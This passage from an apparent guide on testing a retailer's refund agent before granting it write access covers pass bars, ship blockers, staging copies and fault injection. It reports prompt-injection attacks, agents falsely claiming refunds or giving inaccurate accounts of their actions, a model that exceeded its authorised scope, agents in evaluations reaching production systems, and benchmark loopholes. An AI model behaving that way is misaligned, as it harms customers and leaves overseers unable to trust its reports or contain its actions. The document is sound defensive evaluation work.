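Some of the bars were also well below what the assistant already achieved. Before the study began, it completed about 92% to 95% of its tasks and had evidence coverage of 88% to 95%. Maiorano deliberately set both bars at 80%. The task success bar was meant to stop badly broken builds without blocking new features, and the evidence coverage bar was meant to catch a general failure to cite sources but not ordinary variation. The margin on task success was still wide enough when the question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions.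 Such low bars are sensible for a build that only colleagues will use, but task success could have fallen from 98% to 82% without the gate blocking the build. A company about to grant write access should add a second bar based on past performance, such as a drop of no more than three points since the last release.

The safety bar is more worrying. Maiorano describes it as near-zero tolerance, but it allows one failure in twenty. The tests include planted instructions, attempts to extract personal data and questions outside the assistant's subject, so the one failure could be a harmless digression or a leaked password. If each planted instruction independently had a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once, which would be far too high for an agent that pays refunds.

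The pseudocode printed with the study treats every result below its bar as a failure, including latency, where lower is better. Followed literally, it would roll back a build that replied in eight seconds and promote one that took twenty. The decisions in the study don't show this error, so the working software presumably handles latency correctly. The retailer should still write down whether each bar is a minimum or a maximum, and test the gate with a few made-up results.

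Maiorano also checked whether the gate's scoring matched other judgements of the same answers. Two people and a language model reviewed 60 test cases, of which the gate had passed 40 and failed 20, without seeing its verdicts. The model agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60, or 63%. That sounds moderate, but both accepted most answers, so chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

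(0.633 − 0.578) ÷ (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.13

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with the gate was little or no better than chance, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. Their agreement with each other was only fair, at 0.36.

Thirteen of the 22 disagreements between the gate and the model arose because the gate also checked for problems that a judge can't see by reading only the answer. It had failed 16 cases for slowness and four for sending the question through the wrong part of the system. In the other nine disagreements, the model rejected answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off. Even if the model was wrong about a few of these, the gate was probably missing real failures, and its high task-success scores are less reassuring than they look.

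The retailer can use software to compare the refund in the staging database with the refund the policy calls for, so no one needs to judge how good the agent's reply sounds. For dimensions that require judgement, such as whether the agent should have handed a case over, people should check a sample of the scoring by hand.

### Why the bars come before the results

Nobody should relax a pass bar from 0.2% to 0.4% after a bad test. A more common and less obvious mistake is to exclude test cases after seeing the result. Suppose the agent makes wrong refunds on 0.4% of test requests, and the engineer notices that half of the errors involve a promotion that has just ended. Excluding those cases seems fair, and the result drops to 0.2%. But the engineer would not have looked for cases to exclude if the first result had been 0.1%.

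The retailer should therefore record the formula along with the number, as well as what counts as a wrong refund, which requests it will count, which cases it may exclude and how many runs it will do. Rabanser and colleagues similarly chose their metrics before running their experiments, so that their suspicion that reliability was improving slowly could not influence the choice.

The first pass bars will probably contain mistakes, because people set them before testing, when they know least about the agent. The owner can correct a bad bar for the next test, with a written reason and fresh test cases. If the agent missed the original bar, that result still counts as a miss.

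Setting pass bars before testing is becoming a legal duty for some AI systems in the European Union. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, before the system goes on the market or into service. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as a wrong decision in at most 0.2% of cases. The Act doesn't specify the numbers, so companies have to set their own.

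The duty covers only high-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be covered, but an agent that rejects job applicants probably would be. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

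### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

The 0.2% bar is based on the owner's preference for the $150 figure and an estimate that a wrong refund costs $75. Nothing changes suddenly between 0.2% and 0.3%, and if a wrong refund actually cost $100, the bar would be 0.15%.

All of this is true, but the retailer is choosing a number even if it doesn't write one down. If it releases an agent that makes wrong refunds on 1% of requests, it has accepted a loss of $750 a day. With a written bar, finance can dispute the $75 and the owner can be asked to defend the $150, instead of everyone arguing about whether the agent seems ready.

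The exact pass bar also matters only when the result is close. An agent with a 3% error rate fails whether the maximum is 0.2% or 0.3%, and a very good agent passes either way. If the error rate falls between the two, the choice of bar decides the outcome, and the people signing off should know that it was close.

The objection applies much more strongly to bars that rest on judgement alone, such as the retailer's 80% for consistency. Nobody calculated that figure, and 75% or 85% would have been as easy to defend. The retailer should label such bars as judgements and revise them once it has seen how much harm inconsistent answers cause. It should also be wary of combining all ten results into one score, because the weights would be more judgements, and an agent that pays the wrong people could still score well by being fast and cheap.

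## Deciding which failures block the release

An agent could meet nearly every pass bar and still do something in testing that should stop the release. Suppose it makes one wrong write in 10,000 test conversations, which would mean about one every ten days at 1,000 requests a day. The retailer can accept an error that rare if it refunds $20 too much, but not if it sends a parcel to a customer's violent former partner. The four people therefore have to define a ship blocker by what the failure does, not by how often it happens.

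### Three questions to ask about a failure

A failure is a ship blocker if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Could it cause harm that nobody can undo?
- Could it take the agent beyond its authority?
- Could it stay hidden from the people who would have to put it right?

In the first question, "cannot undo" should mean harm that the company couldn't make good even by paying for it. Read literally, the question would make every wrong refund a blocker, because the retailer can only ask for the money back, and the 0.2% bar for wrong refunds would be pointless. The owner has already put a price on most of these errors. For example, a refund for an item returned two days late costs the retailer at most $200, and a check of sample refunds can find it because the order record shows the return date.

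The agent's authority comes from the retailer and, for each order, from the customer who placed it. If the agent misreads the returns policy, it makes a bad decision of a kind it is allowed to make. But it has no authority from either the retailer or the real customer to cancel an order for someone who didn't place it.

The retailer's answers might look like this:

| Failure | Harm nobody can undo? | Beyond its authority? | Could stay hidden? | Result |
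|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the wrong customer's record | Yes, once the parcel leaves | Yes | Yes, until that customer complains | Block |
| Second payment after a timeout | No, it costs a known sum | Yes, the request justified only one | Yes, the customer has no reason to report it | Block |
| Write that obeys an instruction in a customer's message | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, it looks like an ordinary refund | Block |
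| Claim of a refund that never happened | Sometimes | No | Yes, there is no payment to check | Block |
| Write with no log entry | No | No | Yes | Block |
| Stop switch that doesn't stop writes | Yes, the damage continues | Yes, the agent acts after losing permission | No | Block |
| Clumsy wording | No | No | No | Can ship |
| Unnecessary handover to staff | No | No | No | Can ship if task success meets its bar |
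| Reply that takes 25 seconds | No | No | No | Can ship if latency meets its bar |

### How the six blockers happen

Suppose two customers are named Maria Lopez, and one asks the agent to change the delivery address on her order. The agent searches by name, picks the first result and changes the other woman's order. It then tells the woman who asked that her address has been updated. Neither woman notices a problem until her parcel goes to the wrong address.

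A slow connection can cause a double payment. The agent requests an $80 refund and the payment system pays it, but the confirmation arrives too late and the software reports a timeout. The agent tries again, and the payment system treats the second request as a new refund. Each payment looks correct on its own. Because the timeout can affect any customer, an hour of slow responses from the payment provider could double all of that hour's refunds, about 42.

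Customers' messages are supposed to influence the agent, for example when someone asks for a refund on a broken kettle, so "obeys the customer" is too broad to be a blocker. But a customer who writes that head office has waived the returns deadline for this order is trying to give the agent authority that the customer doesn't have. If the agent pays because of that claim, the failure is a blocker even for $10, because the sender can make the claim again.

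If the agent tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't, comparing the database with the policy shows only an unresolved request, just as it would if the agent had said it couldn't help. But the customer stops asking and may miss the bank's deadline for disputing the charge. Bousetouane counted 99 false claims of this kind in 10,000 turns of test conversation. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so this isn't the rate to expect with ordinary customers, but it is high enough to justify checking for false claims. Testers can compare every "I've refunded you" in the agent's replies with the tool calls in the log.

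A missing log or a broken stop switch does no damage alone, but it makes other failures worse. Without a log entry, finance can't tell which similar payments to check. The retailer's exposure is about $8,300 only if someone can stop the agent within an hour. If the switch blocks new conversations but lets the agent finish open ones, or if queued refunds still go out, that figure is too low. The operator should press the switch during a busy staging test and check that no writes arrive afterwards.

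Clumsy wording is different because the customer can see it, it changes no records, and the engineer can fix it next week. But wording is more than a style problem when it commits the company to something. For example, an agent that writes "You will receive $500 in compensation" has exceeded its authority, even if the sentence is well written.

### How agents cope with dishonest customers

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four AI agents as customer service representatives at a simulated bank. The agents had 17 tools, including ones to change contact details, reset PINs and move money, and the bank had 698 policy documents. Another language model played the caller and carried out 107 human-written attacks, such as taking over someone's account or laundering money through the caller's own account. Each agent faced each attack once.

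The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks safely. Each agent stopped seven or eight of the nine card frauds and six to eight of the nine prompt injections, but only one or two of the nine attempts to move criminal money through an account.

Some of these failures weren't unsafe writes. To pass, an agent often had to recognise the warning sign or give the right reason for handing the case to a person, so it could refuse a transfer and still fail. An agent could also have made a bad transfer and passed if its reply sounded careful, because a language model graded the transcripts and no software checked what had happened to the accounts. The test included no honest customers, so it can't show how many genuine requests the safer agents would have refused. The results, which Pai and Xian call preliminary, don't give the retailer an error rate to plan with.

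These results give reason to doubt that an agent will recognise fraud unaided, especially as the test software made the job easier by supplying the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the four agents, had to find the documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

Seventeen of the attacks took several steps, and the agents stopped only four to nine of them. In these attacks, something earlier in the conversation makes a normally acceptable request unsafe. For example, a transfer between a caller's own accounts is ordinary until the caller admits the money is someone else's payroll. The retailer has the same problem if a caller fails an identity check, chats for a while and then asks for a new delivery address. Its testers therefore have to judge each write against the whole conversation.

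### Why an average can't detect a blocker

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a release rule based on the share of simulated cases an agent passes. An agent that passes at least 95% is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected.

Suppose the retailer runs 100 refund cases, and the agent passes 96 and pays twice in the other four. This rule would approve the agent. If production resembled the test, the agent would make 40 double refunds a day, costing $3,000 at $75 each, which is 20 times the loss the owner agreed to tolerate. Even with a 99% threshold, the rule would approve an agent that paid twice in one case out of 100. Maiorano's 95% safety bar has the same weakness.

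Tuan and Sanyal's own framework also lists stricter requirements, which must hold every time the agent runs. For example, a bank's compliance agent must never tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity. But the verdict depends only on the overall pass rate, so an agent could break this rule in four cases out of 100 and still be approved. Tuan and Sanyal call the two thresholds illustrative and say they haven't calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. Tuan founded the company behind the platform used in the study.

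They also describe a real case in which the average would have been misleading. A Vietnamese bank ran an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is legally liable for a missed match. The same fault could have let through other people on the list whose names have accents.

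### An index with a cap for serious failures

The ProofAgent Index, the readiness score from Bousetouane's company ProofAgent.ai, tries to stop good results from hiding bad ones. It combines four scores from 0 to 100: Evaluation (how the agent behaves in tests), Context (the quality of its instructions, data and tools), Compliance and Governance. With equal weights, it takes their geometric mean:

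index = (Evaluation × Context × Compliance × Governance)^(1/4)

A low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If an agent scores 100 on three measures and 20 on the fourth, the ordinary average is 80 and the geometric mean is about 67. That is still above 65, the index's threshold for "ready with caveats", so the geometric mean alone wouldn't stop this agent.

The index therefore has hard blocks, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the rules on tools or missing compliance evidence. Any one of them caps the final score at 64, even for an agent with 95 on all four scores.

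Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, combining two industries, three models and two setups. The basic setup had weak instructions and few controls, and the fuller one had better instructions, data and controls. Each configuration received its index from 25 turns of test conversation and then took a separate ten-turn test, which it passed or failed. The published results fall into three groups:

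| Configurations | Evaluation | Index before the cap | Index after the cap | Hard block | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the basic setup | 2 to 52 | 19.81 to 56.78 | Unchanged | Yes | All failed |
| Two with the weakest model and the fuller setup | 48 and 52.04 | 69.95 and 80.00 | Unchanged | No | Both failed |
| Four with the better models and the fuller setup | 96 to 99 | 80.00 to 92.17 | Unchanged | No | All passed |

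Bousetouane reports an AUC of 0.98 for the index. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one, with a tie counting as half. Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. The index ranks 31 of them correctly and ties on one, so the AUC is 31.5 ÷ 32.

The cap didn't affect this result, because every configuration with a hard block already scored below 64. The published scores therefore can't produce the difference reported in the paper's ablation, which recalculates the AUC with parts of the index removed and gives 0.97 without the cap and 0.98 with it.

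The ablation's AUC of 0.80 for Evaluation alone is further off. The correct value is 1, because every configuration that passed had an Evaluation score of at least 96 and every one that failed had at most 52.04. Evaluation alone therefore does better than the full index, which undermines the paper's claim that the other three scores improved the prediction. The experiment was also a poor way to test that claim, because the separate test measured only behaviour and an agent with poor governance could have passed it easily.

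The two configurations in the middle group are the most worrying because the index rated them "ready with caveats" even though both failed the separate test. In a larger set of trap conversations, the weakest model with the fuller setup produced a defect in 52% of turns. The hard block for "insufficient capability for the deployment risk tier" should arguably have applied to both configurations. The cap would then have lowered both scores to 64, but a block only takes effect if the checks behind it detect the failure.

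The retailer could still report the index both before and after the cap, as the software does, so the engineer can see whether a blocked agent is improving while the decision remains no-go.

### A gate that treats missing evidence as a problem

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Each check has one of three modes. In observe mode, the gate reports a failure but takes no action. In review mode, it sends the case to a person. In block mode, a single failing case stops the release of the whole version.

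Some checks, including those for leaked personal data, exposed passwords and planted instructions, always block, even if someone mistakenly sets them to observe. The retailer should protect its own blocking checks in the same way, because an engineer in a hurry could otherwise turn one into a warning by editing a settings file.

The gate also never treats missing evidence as a reason to promote a version. A case without results is "not evaluable", and the version either goes to a person or stays unevaluated. But in the published formula, a case is "not evaluable" only if it has no results. If nine of a case's ten checks ran, the missing result could go unnoticed unless the software recorded it as a failure, as AGO does when a language model judge returns a malformed score. The retailer should therefore list the results it expects from each test run and treat any missing result as a no-go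 until someone repeats the run.

AGO allows a language model's judgement to block a release only after people have checked the model against cases they labelled themselves. Zeloni and colleagues recommend at least 100 such cases for a serious check. In their tests, a cheap model always returned well-formed scores and plausible explanations but was only slightly better than chance at spotting answers that the documents didn't support, with an AUC of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o reached 0.78, ranging from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject. Most of the retailer's blockers don't need a model's judgement because software can check them, for example by counting the payments on an order.

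The retailer would need its own list of blockers, since AGO's systems answer questions and don't issue refunds. AGO always blocks a release for badly formatted output, but a badly formatted refund request would be harmless if the payment system simply rejected it. Zeloni and colleagues couldn't publish their clients' data, so outsiders can't tell how many bad releases the gate has stopped.

### A model release stopped partly over scope

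In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model for reasons that match two of the retailer's blockers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

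Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. This persistence may have made it worse at staying within its limits, since Jain described a trade-off between the two. A single score for finishing tasks could have gone up while the model became less safe to give write access to.

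These accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report, although Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI confirmed the decision. None gives the threshold or the model's score, so it isn't clear how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the threshold before testing. OpenAI was also deciding about a model for general use, while the retailer is deciding about one agent with a few tools.

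A newer model can be worse at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. A supplier's claim of improvement is therefore no reason to skip the blocker tests on a new model.

OpenAI continued the Astra line after the decision. It made GPT-6.2 Astra available on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

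### Whether zero tolerance makes every launch impossible

With enough tests, almost any failure will appear, and even the most compliant agent on Princeton's tracker sometimes broke a rule. If one failure blocks a release, it may seem that no agent could ever launch.

Zero tolerance can also discourage thorough testing. Suppose the agent makes a duplicate payment in one of every 1,000 conversations. A test of ten conversations will miss this 99% of the time, while a test of 1,000 will miss it only 37% of the time. An engineer who wants to launch soon has a reason to prefer the shorter test.

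The retailer can answer most of this by making the worst writes impossible in the systems that carry them out:

- The refund tool gives each approved refund a unique reference, and the payment system refuses to pay the same reference twice.
- The address and cancellation tools take the customer's identity from the login, and they refuse any order that belongs to someone else.
- The payment system refuses any refund above $200 and pays only to the card used for the order.
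- The software saves a log entry before it sends a write, and it doesn't send the write if saving fails.
- The customer's confirmation comes from the payment system's receipt, and the software holds back any reply that claims a refund without one.
- The stop switch cancels the agent's credentials, so the other systems reject anything it sends afterwards.

The retailer can then block the release if the agent breaches any of these limits, such as by making a second payment. If the agent requests a second payment and the payment system refuses, no money moves, but the testers still record the attempt. They count it against an ordinary pass threshold, because frequent attempts show how heavily the retailer depends on the limit.

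Requiring zero failures is reasonable for these limits because they are ordinary software. The engineer can test them without the language model by sending thousands of forbidden requests directly to the tools. Some should be pairs of identical requests sent at the same moment, since a check for duplicates can fail if both arrive before either is recorded. A working limit will pass however long the test runs, so the engineer has no reason to avoid a longer one.

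There is still an incentive to test the agent's own behaviour less, so the security reviewer, who has less to gain from an early launch, should choose the cases and the number of runs. The rule on missing evidence then prevents anyone from passing by leaving out the difficult cases.

Limits can't stop every bad write. For example, a planted instruction could get the agent to issue a small refund on a real order. The retailer can require that this never happens in testing, but a clean result won't prove that it never will, so the objection still has some force. The retailer can make the trick less profitable by having the refund tool pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item, so that the attacker has to give back the goods to get the money.

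For some writes, no available limit makes the worst outcome acceptable. Requiring a customer to log in, for example, won't stop a former partner who knows the password from getting the address changed. The retailer can withhold permission to change addresses and still let the agent issue small refunds, provided the refund tests have found no blocker.

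## Building a staging test that the agent can fail

The retailer should withhold write access until its staging test has produced failures that people can observe, repeat and contain. The test must report each failure automatically instead of relying on testers to notice it. An engineer must be able to rerun the same case from the same starting point. The staging copy must also be separate from production, so that a failure can't move money or ship a parcel.

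### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the four people think the agent is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Imagine 200 agents like it, of which 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe, and assume that every safe agent passes the test. What a pass tells the retailer then depends on how many unsafe agents also pass:

| Share of unsafe agents that pass | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passed is unsafe |
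|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 95 ÷ 195 ≈ 49% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 120 ≈ 17% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 ÷ 105 ≈ 5% |

With the first test, the chance that the agent is unsafe falls from 50% to 49%, so the retailer learns almost nothing. Adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help much. If the test consists of polite customers with valid claims, an agent that refunds everyone will pass 1,000 cases as easily as ten.

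Taking time to build a better test costs money. In the invented example, wrong refunds by staff cost $600 a day, and those by an agent that just met the 0.2% bar would cost $150. Each month of delay therefore costs the retailer about $13,500, plus the wages it hoped to save. A single very bad day could cost $200,000, so the delay is easy to justify for the agent as proposed.

A longer test is harder to justify when refunds are limited to $50 and an operator can stop the agent within an hour, because the exposure is about $2,100. The retailer might reasonably accept a shorter test in that case. But the $2,100 figure is only right if the limit and the stop switch work, and the retailer needs to test both in staging.

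### Building the copy

The staging copy starts with invented records that agree across systems. If the order database contains a $40 kettle that Maria Lopez bought on 3 June, the payment system needs a $40 payment from her card and the warehouse needs a matching parcel. If the payment system has $45 instead, the agent can't issue a correct refund, and the testers may blame it for a mistake in the data. The records should include awkward cases, such as an item returned one day late, an order staff have already refunded, and an order note with a planted instruction.

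The agent's account in staging should have exactly the permissions it will have in production. If testers use an administrator's account instead, they can't find out whether the order system would reject a change to another customer's order.

The write tools should also be the real ones, connected to disposable data. A stand-in that always returns "refund issued" shows only that the agent called it. The real refund tool checks the limit, creates the payment reference and saves the log entry, and any of these steps could have a bug. The retailer can't copy its payment provider, so it has to use the provider's own test service or a simulation that follows the provider's documented rules.

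After each run, software restores every record to its starting state. Otherwise, if the agent refunds the kettle in the first run, the customer will already have the refund when the second run starts. Leftover data can also help an agent cheat. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how KernelBench, a programming benchmark, left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where the agent's code could read them. The retailer's reset should also cover the test mailbox and anything the agent has saved for later conversations.

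Finally, a simple script should carry out the correct steps for each case, starting from a fresh copy. If the script can't reach the expected result, the case is faulty, and a good agent would fail it too.

### Comparing the database before and after

To grade a run, software copies the database before and after the conversation and lists every difference. It then removes the changes the policy calls for from the list. Any change left is a wrong write, and if an expected change is missing, the agent failed the task.

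For the broken kettle, the expected changes are a new $40 refund and an order status of "refunded". If the list also shows a new address on someone else's order, the agent has made a wrong write, even if its reply was helpful. Some fields change by themselves, such as the time someone last opened a record, so the testers should write down these exceptions before the test.

τ-bench, the airline benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, grades agents in a similar way. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. This is a good method because the agent can't talk its way to a pass, but it has a serious flaw. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct database at the end of these conversations is the same as at the start, so an agent can pass by doing nothing.

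Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves.

The retailer's test could have the same problem. If the agent should refuse the refund in 30 of the 100 cases, an agent that does nothing scores 30%, and one that refunds everyone scores 70%. The retailer should therefore report scores for valid and invalid claims separately. The first agent would then score 0% on the valid claims, and the second would score 0% on the invalid ones.

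A before-and-after comparison also misses damage the agent repairs before the test ends. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the final balance is right, but the customer may have been overdrawn in the meantime. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore grades agents on a record of every write that took effect, including those the agent later reversed. The retailer can do the same by comparing the payment system's own list of transactions with the list it expects.

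### Checking the steps as well as the result

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) adds the checks that τ-bench lacks. The benchmark comes from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, travel and customer support. All the records are synthetic, and each run starts from a fresh copy. A language model simulates the customer.

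Each task has its own list of checks, drawn from six kinds:

- the agent carried out the required actions
- it used the right details, such as the amount and the account
- it took the steps in the required order
- its reply told the customer what the task required
- the records that should have changed did so correctly
- it attempted nothing forbidden, and the protected records stayed the same

The agent passes a task only if it passes every check for that task. In one task, a customer asks for a transfer out of a frozen account. The agent must take the required steps in order, explain the problem and leave the balances unchanged, and it fails if it attempts the transfer. An agent that did nothing would leave the balances unchanged but still fail because it skipped the required steps. Since 529 of the 555 tasks require at least one action, a do-nothing agent could pass at most 26, or under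 5%.

Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 agents, which passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.35%. Grading only the replies inflated scores by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four agents on which the researchers tested this.

In the 165 tasks with checks on forbidden actions or protected records, the agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but passed the whole task 66.8% of the time. Most failures therefore came from not doing the permitted work properly.

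One case closely resembles the retailer's double refund. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 payment correctly, awarded the customer 155 loyalty points and reported this accurately. When the simulated customer asked for further details that the agent didn't have, it wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again. The checks on actions, details, order and reply all passed. The run failed only because the customer's balance was 310 points instead of 155. The language model that graded the replies didn't flag the agent's contradiction.

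This case also shows a gap in the benchmark. Only 200 of its tasks check any records, and only 45 check records that must not change. Even then, the check covers only the fields the task lists, so it could miss a repeated payment elsewhere. The retailer should compare its whole staging database after every run, which is practical because the copy is small.

The retailer should also limit the test's required actions to the steps its policy demands, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing an address. An agent may reach the right result by a route the testers didn't think of, and it shouldn't fail for that.

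### Testing the test

Before relying on a staging test, the retailer should run it on some agents that ought to fail. The simplest is one that does nothing. Another is an over-permissive version of the real agent, with a prompt that tells it to give customers whatever they ask for and an account that can change any order. If this version passes, the test either has too few requests that the agent should refuse or doesn't detect when the agent grants them.

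The testers also need seeded faults in the systems around the agent:

| Seeded fault | What the test should report |
|---|---|
| The payment system accepts the same refund reference twice | Two refunds on one order |
| The refund tool allows $2,000 instead of $200 | A refund above the limit |
| The order system stops checking who owns an order | A change to another customer's order |
| The software skips one log entry in ten | A refund with no log entry |
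| The stop switch blocks only new conversations | A write after the operator pressed the switch |

A fault like the second will show up only if a test case includes a request for more than $200. If the test misses the fault, the security reviewer knows that a case is missing and can add it.

Seeded faults also give a rough estimate of how many unsafe agents would pass. If the reviewer plants ten faults and the test catches eight, it misses about 20% of them. If the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, there is a 17% chance that it is unsafe after passing. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the faults people think to plant are also the ones they write test cases for. The reviewer should therefore choose the faults without telling the engineer who built the test. Ten faults are also far too few to show a figure as low as 5%.

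Li tested the grading in a similar way, with scripted agents whose behaviour was known in advance. One agent always retried writes that appeared to fail, and Li confirmed that it produced duplicates only when the first write had taken effect.

The Australian government's guidance for its agencies has three criteria for staging. The staging environment should mirror production in its configurations, libraries and dependencies. The agency should measure the system's performance in staging against metrics it set beforehand. Its deployment plans should include monitoring AI-specific measures, such as response time and accuracy. These criteria are sensible, but a test could meet all three even if an agent that does nothing would pass it. The retailer should also require that the test has already failed an agent that should fail.

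### Making the tools fail

In a healthy staging environment, every tool works and every reply arrives on time. Production is less reliable, so testers have to cause faults on purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has a useful list of them, including timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits, incomplete responses, changed data formats and out-of-date data.

A test also has to specify what happens when the agent retries. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), half of the retries after a timeout succeed, but a tool that returns a partial result does so again on every retry. In *ReliabilityBench*, a retry can fix an incomplete response. Both temporary and persistent faults happen in practice, so the retailer should inject both. An agent tested only on temporary faults may keep retrying when it should hand the case to staff.

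Some faults produce no error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes tests in which software replaces a correct tool result with a plausible wrong one. At the retailer, the order lookup might return a different order by the same customer. A careful agent would notice that the customer wrote about a kettle but the order is for a lamp.

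The same work has a good method for making faults repeatable. The software uses the task, the step and a fixed starting number to compute when each fault occurs, so the engineer can change the agent and rerun it against exactly the same faults. Without this, a second run might go well just because a timeout happened at a harmless point.

### A double refund after a timeout

When an $80 refund times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment system paid it, so the testers should create three versions of this case. They all look identical to the agent at first. In one, the payment system never received the request. In another, it paid but the confirmation got lost. In the last, it pays 90 seconds later. The customer should receive $80 each time. What the customer actually receives depends on how the agent responds:

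| What the agent does | Never paid | Paid, but confirmation lost | Paid 90 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Retries at once | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Looks for a payment and retries if it finds none | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Retries with the same reference, which the payment system pays only once | $80 | $80 | $80 |

An agent that always retries at once would pass a test with only the first version, and one that always gives up would pass a test with only the second. The third version is the hardest because an agent that sensibly checks for the earlier payment before retrying finds nothing and pays again.

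Li measured how often this happens, using six simulated services and nine models. When a write had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, the six most capable models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. The rate was 56% when the write took effect late. It was 74% when the network delivered the same request twice, because no error occurred and the agent had no reason to check. Across the models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

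These figures come from writes such as emails, tickets and charges. In Li's simulation, repeating a refund has no further effect, so the figures don't predict how often the retailer's agent would pay twice. They show that a better model doesn't solve the problem. Li also proves that no agent can avoid duplicates just by checking, unless it knows the longest time a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking worked in 99% of cases. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84%.

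Putting a unique reference on every write worked much better. When all the services accepted one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs with a fault. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the reference off its first attempt or changed it when it retried, which is a good reason to have the refund tool, rather than the agent, supply the reference on every attempt.

The prompt in Li's study included an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could have resolved. The retailer should therefore test the agent with its production prompt and no extra warnings. The software under the agent can also repeat a write without informing the agent. When that software retried failed calls automatically, the share of runs in which every write happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The engineer should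 check whether the retailer's payment software also retries failed calls.

Even if the customer receives only one payment, the retailer's records may be wrong. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after a write took effect. A unique reference prevented duplicates, but when Xu switched off the step that compares records after a restart, the software couldn't determine the outcome of any of the 100 interrupted writes. The same failure at the retailer would leave the order still showing an open request after the money had gone out. After each crash they cause, the testers should check that the log, the order and the payment agree.

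Half-completed transactions need the same check. The testers can stop the software after it marks the order as refunded but before it sends the money. The customer would then have no refund, and staff would see a closed case. After restarting, a good system would finish the payment or reopen the case.

With all of Xu's protections on, the system handled only about a seventh as many operations in a given time as the simplest version. Faults in saving the evidence left 75 of 100 writes unresolved, because the software does not close a write without that evidence. The slower speed probably won't matter for a refund agent with 1,000 requests a day, but staff will need a way to deal with refunds that get stuck. Xu tested one system on one computer at a time, using saved model responses, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

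### Keeping staging apart from production

In 2026, agents in misconfigured evaluations reached real organisations' systems. Telling an agent to stay in the test environment isn't enough to keep it there, and neither is giving it a staging-only task. PocketOS's agent had such a task when it found a token that worked in production.

The retailer should run staging on a separate network that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list. Staging needs its own credentials, which production rejects, and no file the agent can read should contain a production credential. All email should go to a test mailbox, whatever address the agent enters. The provider's test payment service should have no link to a bank account.

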